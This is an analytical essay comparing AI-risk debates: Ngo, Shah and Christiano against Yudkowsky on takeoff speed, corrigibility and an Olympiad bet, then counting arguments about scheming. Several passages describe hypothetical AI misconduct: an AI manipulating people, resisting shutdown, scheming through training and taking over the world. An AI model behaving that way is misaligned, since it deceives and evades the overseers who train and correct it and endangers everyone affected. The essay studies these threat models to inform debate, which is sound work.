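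Ngo argued that even people of low intelligence have the general intelligence that Yudkowsky thinks chimpanzees lack. He said it would be an odd coincidence if AI without much of it could surpass those people at science but never match Einstein, because Yudkowsky himself regards the gap between such similar minds as narrow. Yudkowsky replied that he expected such AI to reach its limit below both those people and Einstein. Ngo called this a strong prediction and looked for a way to test it on someone at the 10th percentile of intelligence.

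Ngo first proposed giving a person an introductory economics textbook for a month, then asking both that person and GPT-3 questions such as what inflation is and whether printing money raises it. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 had not learned from textbooks. He thought a fairer contest would have the person read about 1,000 Reddit arguments about inflation and write more like them. He would not guess how many people could beat GPT-3 after reading the textbook. Neither result would have changed his mind, because he was willing to accept that GPT-3 might be superhuman at rearranging sentences about economics, a skill he considered even less relevant to science than a calculator's perfect arithmetic.

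Ngo then imagined a later GPT that could debate an economics professor as an equal. Yudkowsky asked whether its points would be new or ones it had read on the internet. Ngo said that new points would be very hard to verify, and that most professors might not have any either, so he chose points it had read. Yudkowsky said that an AI could do that without being able to do science. He also would not accept good reviews of an AI's papers as evidence that it could do science, because he did not trust the reviewers. He found a 2015 news story about three MIT students who had fooled scientific journals with machine-generated nonsense. Ngo didn't think this view was unreasonable, but he noted that it made tests on which they disagreed harder to find.

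Finally, Ngo made what he called an advance prediction, that "math is like go and therefore can be done shallowly". Programs had beaten the best human Go players without being able to do much else. Yudkowsky also thought mathematics was shallower than science, though perhaps not as shallow as Go. He had already told Ngo that he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ends, but not with one designing nanomachinery.

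The Riemann hypothesis was proved with the help of AI in November 2026. Ngo and Yudkowsky had both allowed for this, so it doesn't favour either of them. It also doesn't show that the AI's thinking was shallow, because they had never agreed on how to recognise shallow thinking except by the tasks it can do. Yudkowsky had pointed out this difficulty himself, saying that if AI started to produce correct science papers, he would wonder whether it had "shallowly learned stuff that adds up to deep stuff". He could then call the thinking deep while Ngo called it shallow.

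Yudkowsky named one feat that he thought no AI would perform before the world ended: making two strawberries that are identical at the cellular level, though not necessarily the molecular level, and putting them on a plate. Ngo found this a reasonable bar. The drawback of this test is that, on Yudkowsky's view, nobody would be alive to confirm his prediction.

### What the participants blamed

Ngo concluded afterwards that "different underlying attitudes towards high-level abstractions" had held back the discussion, as they had Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson. He thought that more debate would probably run into the same problem. He suggested that it would be more productive for someone to learn Yudkowsky's worldview well enough to rederive its conclusions and explain them in a new way.

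Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had his own long exchange with Yudkowsky that autumn, offered a more specific explanation, which he called "a bit of a guess". He thought Yudkowsky believed in strong regularities that hold across nearly all possible futures. When someone describes a hopeful future, Yudkowsky looks for the place where it breaks a regularity, and that part seems obviously improbable to him. The other person sees the description as one scenario among many and, because any detailed scenario is unlikely, does not consider an unlikely detail much of an objection.

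This fits Ngo and Yudkowsky's argument about governments. Yudkowsky expected them to handle AGI about as badly as the United States had handled Covid-19, when regulators stopped hospitals from using their own tests. Ngo said one could also conclude that governments will restrict new technologies at colossal expense, even when the risk of serious harm is small. Yudkowsky called this "absurdly, absurdly optimistic" and accused him of finding the right abstract gloss to put on a massive failure. Ngo answered that he was showing that Yudkowsky had picked the pessimistic interpretation, and that the optimistic one wasn't his main prediction. He asked what would have led anyone to forecast the lockdowns, and Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't forecast them.

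Yudkowsky thought competent government would break a rule about how politics works, while Ngo thought the evidence left it possible. Christiano's account explains this disagreement better than a difference in level of abstraction does, because both men were generalising from the same pandemic.

Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, a reader's notes on the series, offers a simpler explanation. The reader thought that the two men spent too much time on principles of reasoning and that Ngo seldom stated his own opinions, which made it hard to tell what views lay behind his questions. The logs support this, since Ngo told Yudkowsky that he had mostly been trying to clarify Yudkowsky's views rather than make claims of his own. Ngo later set out his own case, but the same reader still wondered "What even is the case here?" after finishing it.

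### Should people reason from a mainline?

The exchange about governments bothered a commenter called Vaniver. To Vaniver, Yudkowsky seemed to be describing the future he expected, while Ngo seemed to be offering optimism to balance Yudkowsky's pessimism. More generally, Vaniver felt that other people in these debates often said things that were "not absurd" instead of things "on their mainline", meaning the single course of events they treated as most likely and reasoned from.

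Shah did not see why anyone should want a mainline. He thinks of the future as a range of possibilities with different probabilities, and when he says that something might happen, he means that a fair share of those possibilities include it. He understood having a mainline to mean being confident about many separate questions at once. He compared this to keeping only one hypothesis, which he thought was obviously a bad way to reason about something so uncertain. Christiano was sceptical of mainlines for similar reasons.

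Vaniver's defence was that people who never commit to one consistent future can combine features that don't go together. For example, half of all whole numbers are even and half are odd. Someone who treats the two properties as independent will multiply ½ by ½ and conclude that a quarter of numbers are both, when none are. Vaniver's practical example was lab-grown meat. By Vaniver's reading of one analysis, some of the industry's targets require larger bioreactors and others require smaller ones, so no factory could meet them all. A hopeful story about AI might contain the same kind of mistake, and filling in the details of one example is a way to check.

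Shah replied that the error can go the other way. Half of whole numbers are even and a quarter are divisible by 4, so the same method of multiplying the fractions gives one-eighth for numbers that are both. The right answer is a quarter, because every number divisible by 4 is even. Observers made a similar mistake about OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the video game Dota. They listed the abilities it would need, such as long-term planning and teamwork, and thought that no algorithm was likely to have them all, but a fairly standard algorithm was enough. Treating features as independent makes a future seem too likely if the features conflict and too unlikely if they support each other.

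Vaniver answered that people looking for a solution are especially prone to the first error, because they can keep adding attractive features until the problem seems solved. Shah agreed that this would be a mistake but denied that he was making it. Nobody produced evidence about which error is more common in forecasts about AI.

Vaniver and Shah ended up closer together. Vaniver retreated to the claim that a mainline is worth having on this subject, much as a start-up founder benefits from a plan that will almost certainly change. A mainline could also be just the most likely of several futures, with a probability well under 50%. Shah said that by this definition he had been talking about his mainline some of the time, and about one of his ten most likely futures for most of the rest.

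### The same accusation in reverse

Ngo had accused Yudkowsky of trusting abstractions too much. In November Yudkowsky made nearly the opposite complaint to Shah and to his own readers, saying that everyone more optimistic than he was kept their descriptions abstract because any concrete plan would look much more obviously wrong. His example was an AGI that "just helps humans". An optimist can imagine it handing over the recipe for advanced nanotechnology when asked how powerful it is, and giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it is, without noticing that these are two different systems.

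Shah said that he had the same experience with stories about doom. He could follow the part in which a misaligned superintelligence kills everyone, but he found the stories too vague about how people would build it and why it would be so badly misaligned.

Each then gave the other some of the detail he had asked for. Shah suggested an AI assistant that inspects a neural network and gives its parts names that people can understand, and another that searches for inputs on which a system would behave badly. Yudkowsky said that "AIs helping us with alignment" could mean three things:

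- a weak system that helps to review the literature, which is safe but makes no real difference
- a very smart system that works out how to build safe AI, which is powerful enough to kill everyone
- more tricks for training and interpreting the networks people already have, which he had always expected them to try and did not expect to be enough

Shah said he definitely meant the last of these. He agreed that separating them was good, but found it "revealing that this is not in fact the crux of disagreement".

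Yudkowsky's story began with MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind. He imagined a much larger system of this kind, trained on video games, text, puzzles and robot tasks. It might learn that some of its problems depended on the people who write the text, and start manipulating those people. The developers would see the warning sign but be unable to fix the underlying problem, while AGI became easier for others to build. Shah doubted that this would happen as quickly as Yudkowsky believed, but accepted that it would happen eventually and didn't think it was what divided them.

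The discussion got closer to the real disagreement with a more ordinary example. Developers train an AI to reply to tweets and emails, people rate the replies, and everyone hopes the AI will still behave well once it is powerful enough to be dangerous. Yudkowsky expected its abilities to carry over to the new situation but not its willingness to accept correction, which he calls corrigibility. Shah saw no particular reason to expect the system to be safe and no strong reason to expect it to be unsafe. He pointed out that nobody would believe a driving robot must fail on red cars just because it was trained on blue ones.

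Yudkowsky's reason was that researchers at MIRI had tried for years, and failed, to describe a capable AI that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to make them do it. He and Shah then found that they had been using "corrigibility" differently. Yudkowsky meant whatever stops an AI from fighting its designers after they have built it wrong, while Shah had also applied the word to an AI that keeps learning what people want. They settled most of that difference, but Shah still could not see why Yudkowsky was so confident. Yudkowsky compared AI to rockets, which tend to explode unless engineers get every part right, because the forces are so large compared with the strength of the materials. Shah agreed that guaranteeing safety would require solving every problem Yudkowsky listed, but he did not agree that people would almost certainly die without that guarantee.

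### Was there a level mismatch?

The argument about recursive self-improvement comes closest to passing the three-part test. Both claims could be true, because a very smart AI could still foom even though AI first became capable by other means. Restating the claims exposed a premise that linked them, and Yudkowsky accepted it. The second condition is only half met, because Ngo counted the progress of deep learning against the abstraction, but Yudkowsky said at once that the two were compatible. They cleared up the confusion quickly, but doing so did little to settle what they expected from future AI.

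Ngo and Yudkowsky had an ordinary disagreement about how AI would develop. Ngo expected AI to become superhuman at programming, many other white-collar jobs and many kinds of scientific research while it was still far from AGI. Yudkowsky said he would be "very pleasantly surprised" by even five years in which AI could dramatically increase the world's wealth and people used it for that. He added that no single principle ruled this out, so their forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, but they assigned very different odds to the same events.

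The conversation with Shah is stronger evidence against a mismatch. Both men discussed the same training method and the same kind of system, but they disagreed about how likely it was to end in disaster. The first condition fails because their probabilities conflict, and the third fails because they still disagreed after the discussion became concrete.

Shifts between levels of abstraction made the disagreement harder to find. At the end of one session, Yudkowsky said he was surprised by how badly he had done at staying concrete, which he had asked for himself. He wanted a moderator to shut down digressions into abstraction, but Ngo wasn't sure this would help, because he thought the argument relied heavily on some of the abstractions.

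Shah described the gap most clearly in his last messages. He thought that any answer to how hard alignment is had to be a claim about either the space of possible minds or specific ways of building superintelligence. MIRI's Rob Bensinger had sent him an earlier discussion that Yudkowsky thought addressed some of Shah's questions. Shah could find almost no claims of either kind in it, except that superintelligent consequentialists would find ways to manipulate people. He agreed that misaligned ones would, but he had been asking why they would be misaligned.

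## Why did Christiano and Yudkowsky find so little to bet on?

Paul Christiano expects AI to transform the economy visibly before it becomes powerful enough to take over the world. Yudkowsky expects the economy to look fairly normal until shortly before the world ends. The two argued about this in an online chat in September 2021 (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Frustrated at hearing that events kept surprising people like him, Christiano offered to bet on any topic Yudkowsky liked. By the end of the year they had found one disagreement they could score, about a mathematics contest for school students.

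### What exactly did Christiano predict?

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano predicted that world output, the total value of everything people produce, would double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. The world economy was growing at 3% to 4% a year in 2021, which doubles it in roughly twenty years. Christiano calls this a slow takeoff, although 19% growth would surprise most economists. He put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 30%.

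Slow in this sense doesn't mean smooth. The essay *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could improve steadily and still have little effect on the economy until it was about to take over. A comment on that essay gives the arithmetic for a simple case. Suppose that AI output just adds to human output, that human output stays at 1, and that AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from 1 to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Over the four years before that, the total went from 1.01 to 2. That is a hair short of doubling, and ordinary growth in the human part would make up the difference. The same sum for other growth rates gives this:

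| AI output multiplies each year by | First one-year doubling of the total | The four years before it | Takeoff, by Christiano's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3 to 6 | 1.05 to 3 | Slow |
| 3 | 2 to 4 | 1.01 to 2 | Slow, but only just |
| 4 | 1.5 to 3 | 1.00 to 1.5 | Fast |

AI grows at a constant rate in every row, but the last row counts as a fast takeoff. So someone could agree with Christiano that AI will improve without jumps and still bet against his prediction.

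### Does a worse version come first?

Christiano's main reason was that people can usually build a worse version of a technology before they can build a good one. If the worse version is useful, somebody will sell it, and the profits will attract competitors who improve it step by step. He applied the same reasoning to self-improvement, arguing that if some AI could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, an earlier one could have done it in a month and would have got there first. He expected AI to take over AI research at about the point where it worked as fast as the human researchers, so that the time to double AI's output would fall from a year to six months, then three.

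Yudkowsky accepted that a worse version nearly always exists, but denied that its effect must be proportionate. His favourite comparison was a nuclear reactor. If each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, the reaction dies out, and if it produces 1.001, about 0.2% more, the reaction grows. Starting from a million neutrons, the first reactor has about 45 left after 10,000 rounds, and the second has about 22 billion. He also asked where to find the cryptocurrency that had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and a tenth of its transactions.

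Yudkowsky had separate reasons to doubt that AI would noticeably change world output. Regulators might keep self-driving cars off the road for years after the cars worked, and an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves almost no time if approval takes months. World output also includes so many goods and services that a breakthrough in one hardly changes it. He therefore expected output to stay on its usual path until an AI bypassed the human economy. So although he argued for a sudden takeoff, he expected world output, the best-known smooth curve, to stay smooth for longer than Christiano did.

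The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, found the reactor comparison confusing because nothing in AI research corresponds to neutrons dying out. An AI that makes programmers slightly faster already contributes to the next AI. Research would behave like a reactor only if improvements in AI brought no extra progress over a wide range and then, past some point, brought a huge amount. Alexander thought such a pattern needed its own evidence. Yudkowsky's evidence was that humans had gone to the Moon with brains not very different from a chimpanzee's.

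Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas companies will select AI for usefulness from the start. Alexander compared evolution to a company that makes brilliant products for years but forgets to set up a sales department, then goes from selling nothing to selling millions of units overnight. A company that cares about profit would not miss such an easy gain. Yudkowsky granted that AI might therefore develop differently, but he thought humans were proof that a small change in design can bring many abilities at once. In his view, Christiano had shown only that AI might avoid such a change, not that it would.

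### Go programs and one Go program

Yudkowsky's best example from AI was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress for a living, joined him and Christiano for a second logged conversation, in which the three tried to work out how large a jump AlphaGo had been.

Christiano compared AlphaGo with earlier Go programs, which had improved by about one "stone" (a standard step in a player's strength) a year from 1980 to 2015. AlphaGo was four or five stones better than the best programs of four years earlier, and extra computing power accounted for one of those stones. This put it barely ahead of the trend. A later version was much stronger, and Christiano initially judged it to be about five years ahead of its nearest competitor.

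Christiano then redid the calculation in Elo, the rating system used in chess. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year. DeepMind rated the later version some 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, a gain that would have taken 16 years at the normal rate but took about five. After allowing for better hardware and for a rating method that exaggerates differences at the top, he settled on ten years ahead of schedule, and agreed that this was "just a lot bigger than 5". So Yudkowsky was right that something unusual had happened, even by the measure Christiano chose.

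Christiano's explanation was that few people had been working on Go, a field of hobbyists and small teams, before a large laboratory moved in. Chess programs had received far more attention, so he offered their ratings by year as a fairer comparison. Yudkowsky guessed that the chess graph would bend upwards a little for Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, then flatten, then jump when DeepMind arrived. But he had no strong opinion, and could not remember anyone saying at the time that chess had broken its trend. Christiano didn't know how much difference neural networks had made to chess either.

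Readers had a similar argument about GPT-3. One of them, Matthew Barnett, posted a graph of how well language models predict the next word in a standard collection of text. GPT-3 was perhaps a year or two ahead of the trend. The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that nobody could have predicted GPT-3's new abilities from that graph, such as learning tasks from a few examples. Yudkowsky agreed, and asked what it means to expect gradual progress if the quantity that improves smoothly has no known connection to the abilities people care about.

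This is Yudkowsky's strongest argument, because it applies even if every curve on record is smooth. Christiano answered that he would happily predict jobs, revenue or any benchmark, and that Yudkowsky should propose something else if he disliked all of those. The request was reasonable, but it does not establish which score on Barnett's graph would be dangerous.

### Was it a level mismatch?

The argument about precedents passes the three-part test. Most technologies could improve gradually when many firms compete to improve them, even if one Go program leapt ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky nevertheless used AlphaGo as evidence against Christiano's whole way of reasoning, and Christiano worked hard to play down its significance. Once both claims are about the same thing, the question is whether the first dangerous AI will come from a neglected field, as AlphaGo did, or from a crowded industry.

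Yudkowsky asked almost exactly this on the second day, when he wondered whether AGI would resemble a single invention or a measure of how well a whole industry is doing. Christiano agreed that this was the difference between them. He added that innovations seldom have a big impact straight away, since they start small and become more like industries as they grow. The Wright brothers' aeroplane, for example, needed years of improvement before it affected how people travelled. Yudkowsky thought that important inventions often come from areas where few people are investing, and that spending a trillion dollars on AI in general would not prevent this.

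Their main forecasts fail the first condition. Either output doubles over four years before it doubles over one year, or it does not, and Yudkowsky considered it "massively overdetermined" that it would not. If they had cleared up the confusion about AlphaGo, they would still have had an ordinary disagreement about the future of one industry.

They also talked past each other in a simpler way. Cotra asked Yudkowsky whether he would change his mind about AI if the difference between chimpanzees and humans turned out to be mostly brain size. He explained at length why early humans had overtaken elephants and dinosaurs. When Christiano asked whether they were not discussing the gap between chimpanzees and humans, Yudkowsky said he hadn't thought so and apologised.

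### The search for a bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky both forecast the near future by extending trends, which they expected to hold for a while. Yudkowsky said that on most questions he would just ask a superforecaster. As Alexander put it, their two worlds "look the same until you are dead." Christiano found this suspicious, because if both theories made the same predictions about everything before the end, past events could not be evidence for Yudkowsky's over his own. Yudkowsky answered that he expected some trends to break but could not say which, just as he could not have predicted in 2015 that the trend in Go would break.

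They tried several tests:

| Proposed test | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Income from Codex, OpenAI's programming model | Yudkowsky would not have been surprised by stagnation or by a massive leap |
| World output grows 10% in a year because of AI | Yudkowsky could win only when the world ended |
| Factories that build factories | Only Christiano could win it, and Yudkowsky expected the signs in his own favour to come late |
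| AI passes a strict Turing test, in which skilled judges try to tell it from a person | Neither expected this until very late |
| AI moves from average to expert human level faster and faster | Christiano also expected years rather than decades |
| A basket of trends, some of which break upwards | Nobody specified the basket |

Christiano and Yudkowsky's most promising idea was to bet on a basket of trends. They would learn little from a single trend, but Yudkowsky's view implied that more trends would break than Christiano expected. Christiano said that any way of counting the breaks would give them a bet. Yudkowsky worried that Christiano would just offer the market's odds on such surprises, and they moved on.

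Christiano's rough guess was that Codex's income would start below $10 million a year and then double annually, which gives at most $160 million by 2025. Yudkowsky half-offered to bet on "literally anything else but that". In December 2025 Anthropic announced that its programming tool, Claude Code, had reached $1 billion in annualised revenue six months after its general release. Christiano's guess was too low for programming tools as a whole. But one product's sudden success doesn't show that the whole market jumped, so Christiano and Yudkowsky could still have disagreed about the result, as they did about AlphaGo.

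Christiano also volunteered a prediction that Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, would do worse than other companies exposed to AI, because competitors would erode its profit margins. Instead, Nvidia became the most valuable company in the world. Yudkowsky had made no prediction about Nvidia, so under the rule they had agreed on, he could not claim credit.

### The Olympiad bet

In the comments on the first log, Yudkowsky said he might be more optimistic than Christiano about AI proving theorems. This led them to discuss the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which pupils try to solve six problems. Christiano first thought an AI had about a 1% chance of winning gold by 2024. He raised this after looking up past contests and finding that four correct solutions are sometimes enough for gold. When Yudkowsky heard that the forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting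 site, was 8% for 2025, he said his own figure was at least 16%.

In early 2022, Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* set out the final terms of their bet, which was for credibility rather than money. Christiano gave an 8% chance to an AI winning gold under contest conditions in any year from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem in one of those contests. He treated Yudkowsky's probability for gold as exactly 16%.

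The usual way to score such a bet is to divide the probabilities that the two people gave to whatever happened, and take the logarithm to base 2:

| Result | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 8% | 16% | log₂(16/8) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky |
| No gold | 92% | 84% | log₂(92/84) ≈ 0.13 bits to Christiano |

One bit means that someone who had trusted the two men equally, and has no other evidence, should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. Without a gold medal, the same person would have ended up at 52 to 48 in Christiano's favour. Yudkowsky stood to gain more because he took the bigger risk, with what he thought was an 84% chance of losing a little.

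In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems within the time limits. Both scored 35 points out of 42, the threshold for gold. Neither solved problem 6, the hardest under Christiano's rule. A Google DeepMind system had solved problem 6 in 2024 and finished one point short of gold, but it took up to three days on some problems. Problem 6 also wasn't the hardest under Christiano's rule that year, because the rule picks problem 3 when problem 3 is combinatorics and problem 6 is algebra. So Yudkowsky won the bet on gold, but the outcome Christiano had given a 4% chance did not happen.

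A commenter under Christiano's post wrote that a prediction market on the question had resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming." It is less clear whether Yudkowsky commented, though he had nothing to concede. Christiano had promised to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and that of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. He had said he would move somewhat less if AI won gold without solving the hardest problems, which is what happened. The commenter reported only that Christiano confirmed the result, not whether he made those updates.

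### How much can one contest show?

By Christiano's own account, his bet with Yudkowsky on theorem proving would settle very little. He had never worked in the field, and he described the bet as mostly a test of one intuition about it. There was hardly any trend to extrapolate. Few people had invested in theorem proving, and it was worth little money, so a sudden jump there, like AlphaGo's in Go, would not have contradicted his claim that progress is gradual in crowded industries.

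Yudkowsky later said he had seen the Metaculus number and doubled it to get his 16%, so his forecast did not come from his theory of intelligence either. Another commenter under the post thought observers should barely change how much they trusted either man, since neither had put much work into the question. Christiano agreed that this would be reasonable, and moved a sentence about doubling the weight given to Yudkowsky to a footnote.

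Even if both had worked hard on their numbers, 8% and 16% would be too close for one contest to show clearly which was better. Yudkowsky gained a full bit because the unlikely outcome happened, but if 16% was the right probability, his expected gain was only 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits. It would take around twenty independent bets of this kind to expect a gain of one bit.

The bet was also about when AI would reach gold, not how smoothly it would get there. AI reached gold in 2025, much earlier than Christiano expected, but it had already come within one point of gold in 2024. A person could believe in smooth progress and have misjudged its speed. This makes his promised update on hard takeoff puzzling. Moving from 30% to 50% multiplies the odds by 2.3, which is more than one bit of evidence, yet he said the contest hardly bore on the question. He explained that a gold would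 suggest that engineering effort limits progress more than the slow growth of models does. If so, a burst of effort could produce a burst of progress.

### What has happened to takeoff since?

World output has not come close to doubling in either four years or one year, so Christiano's prediction has not been resolved. Forecasters on Metaculus gave it a 69% chance in 2022, about four percentage points lower than before the debate.

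In the second log, Christiano and colleagues discussed how much anyone would spend on building AGI, which tests the disagreement more directly than the Olympiad does. Yudkowsky said that once spending on particular AGI projects passed $50 billion, observers should weakly begin to suspect that Christiano was right. He thought that spending of $10 trillion would be perhaps twenty times more likely in Christiano's world than in his own, which would make it over four bits of evidence. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. This is the crowded and expensive industry that Christiano described, although planned spending may not happen and data centres serve many models.

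Progress at the frontier has looked fairly steady too. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, it reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record. This beat the trend, but five points is only about four months of normal progress. Eight days after Fable 5.2's release, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that OpenAI's newest model had roughly tied it. No laboratory is pulling far ahead of the others on this measure. But the index is an average over many tests, and Yudkowsky's point was that such averages can stay smooth while something important changes underneath.

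Whether AI is speeding up AI research is more central to their disagreement. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reported in October that Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

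Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior figure at Google DeepMind, seemed to take a different view in an interview published on November 29. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reported that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Both statements could be true. Each advance may be harder than the last, and if so, a lab would need more and more help from AI just to keep up its old pace. Or the help may be too recent to show in the October figures. His remark can't settle this because he gave no measurement.

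For now the evidence fits Christiano slightly better, since he expected AI to become useful in research well before it could do the work alone. But he also expected humans and AI together to become twice as productive at some point before takeoff, and Google DeepMind's October report shows no sign of that yet. Yudkowsky's view allows for steady progress up to the threshold, so steady progress is only weak evidence against him.

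### Does the 2026 debate repeat the pattern?

In 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came to expect a much faster takeoff. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on November 13, he predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Two weeks later he published *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, in which the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

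The gap between 2030 and 2040 could partly be a mismatch, with the two dates referring to different events. AI could match the best experts by 2030 and still need another ten years to automate everything, because people would have to build the robots and get permission to use them. Yudkowsky drew the same distinction in 2021 between what AI can do and what it is allowed to do in the economy.

Patel also relied heavily on how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. That supports his case only if AI research shares whatever made progress in mathematics so fast. Mathematicians can check a proof easily, while AI researchers often have to run an expensive experiment to find out whether an idea works. For similar reasons, Christiano doubted that an Olympiad medal was much evidence about takeoff, though AI has since achieved far more in mathematics.

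The important difference from 2021 is the dates. Patel expects AI to equal the best AI researchers by about the end of 2028, and Erdil thinks an explosion that goes beyond human experts by then is unlikely. These are not quite the same event, and Patel would need to attach a probability to his forecast before anyone could score it. But they disagree about something that people should be able to observe within a few years.

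## Do arguments for AI doom concern all possible AIs or the ones being built?

Arguments that AI will destroy humanity differ greatly in how much they assume about the AI. Svarc's *Defending Alignment* discusses one with only two premises: that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. The argument covers the next few thousand years and does not mention any method of building AI.

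*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares, makes the narrower claim that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, using "anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, 2026). To defend this claim, they need an argument about current techniques as well as one about superintelligence.

### The book's argument, step by step

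The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out the book's core argument as three premises and a conclusion in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). He wrote the essay after long discussions with Soares, shortly before joining Anthropic. The table below adds a last column with each claim's level of abstraction.

| Step | Claim | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | AIs built with anything like current techniques will have a tangle of strange, alien drives that happened to earn high reward in training | Instance |
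| Premise 2 | What an AI with such drives most wants is a world that humans would find basically worthless | Class |
| Premise 3 | A superintelligence with such drives could take over the world and get what it most wants | Class |
| Conclusion | A superintelligence built with anything like current techniques will take over and create a worthless world | Instance |

Premises 2 and 3 apply to any mind of the kind they describe, whoever builds it. Only premise 1 is about training. It is an instance claim, but a very broad one, because it also covers future methods that resemble today's. *IABIED Book Review* quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares drop even this restriction. They write that a mature AI's preferences are vanishingly unlikely to match ours "no matter how it was trained", which is a class claim if read literally.

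Carlsmith sees the argument as a new version of an older one, which held that an AI's values had to be "exactly right". On that view, a superintelligence that pursued slightly wrong values as hard as it could would leave nothing people care about. The older argument needed little evidence about training, since almost any method would get the values at least slightly wrong. In a comment Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says the book does not rely much on this idea, because current technology is too crude to get an AI's values even nearly right. So the new version depends more on what current training does.

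One argument for premise 1 starts from another class claim, that most possible goals are bad for us. It also needs a linking premise, that training does not favour good goals strongly enough to make up for their rarity. Yudkowsky and Soares support the linking premise with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people ended up wanting sweet food and sex, and now they use calorie-free sweeteners and contraception.

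Carlsmith points out that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection could not have made it a motive, whereas language models learn what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean from human writing early in their training. He grants that an AI can understand a concept without caring about it, but he thinks training is more likely to build motives out of concepts the AI already has.

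### What does counting goals prove?

The book's website answers the question of why an AI would pursue anything other than what its developers trained it to pursue. The answer is headed "Because there are many ways to perform well in training." This is a counting argument, which infers that an outcome is likely because it can happen in many ways.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) attacked Carlsmith's own earlier version of the counting argument, which concerns scheming. A scheming AI behaves well in training so that it can pursue its own goals later. According to the argument, an AI that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn a high reward, while a schemer can have almost any goal, because behaving well for now serves nearly all of them. In that sense there are more possible schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect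 training to produce one.

Belrose and Pope replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to add pairs of numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such pairs and 19,999 possible answers, but the network saw only 992 examples. A rule could fit those examples and give any answer at all for every other pair. Real networks do far better than a rule picked at random from those that fit, which would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting any particular new pair right.

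Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced networks that fail in this way by rewarding them for doing badly on examples outside their training set. These networks were nearly perfect on the training examples but no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training found a network that got 98.5% of the new examples right, even though bad networks were close by.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that people should treat all possibilities as equally likely when they have no reason to favour any of them. Suppose an AI could end up with any one of 100 goals, of which 99 are bad for people and one is good. The good goal has a 1% chance if all the goals are equally likely, but its chance is *w* / (*w* + 99) if training makes it *w* times as likely as each bad one.

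| Weight of the good goal (each bad goal = 1) | Chance that the AI gets it |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1% |
| 99 | 50% |
| 891 | 90% |
| 9,801 | 99% |

Every row has 99 bad goals. As in the restaurant example, we take the starting odds from the general figure, here 1 to 99, and multiply them by a factor based on the particular case. The first row covers training that works against the good goal, which might happen if people reward flattery more than honesty.

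The number of goals also depends on how someone divides them up. Splitting each bad goal into two gives 198 bad goals, and equal weights then give the good one a chance of only 0.5%, although nothing about the AI has changed. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the problem with Bertrand's paradox. Draw a triangle with equal sides inside a circle, so that its corners touch the circle, and then draw a random line across the circle. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is:

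- 1/3, if the line joins two random points on the circle
- 1/2, if it crosses a radius at right angles at a random point
- 1/4, if its midpoint is a random point inside the circle

"Random" has no definite meaning here until someone says how to pick the line. The essay's writer thinks many disagreements about alignment arise the same way, because people picture the space of possible minds differently and argue as if they disagreed about the facts. A commenter objected that people do disagree about the facts, and the writer admitted phrasing the point badly.

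Belrose and Pope put the chance that future AIs will spontaneously start scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less, which is more confident than their argument allows. If nobody knows how training weights the goals, any row of the table could be right. They also offered some separate evidence. For example, scheming seems to need chains of if-then reasoning that would be hard for a network to carry out internally. That point is weaker now that models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

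### What do the defenders say?

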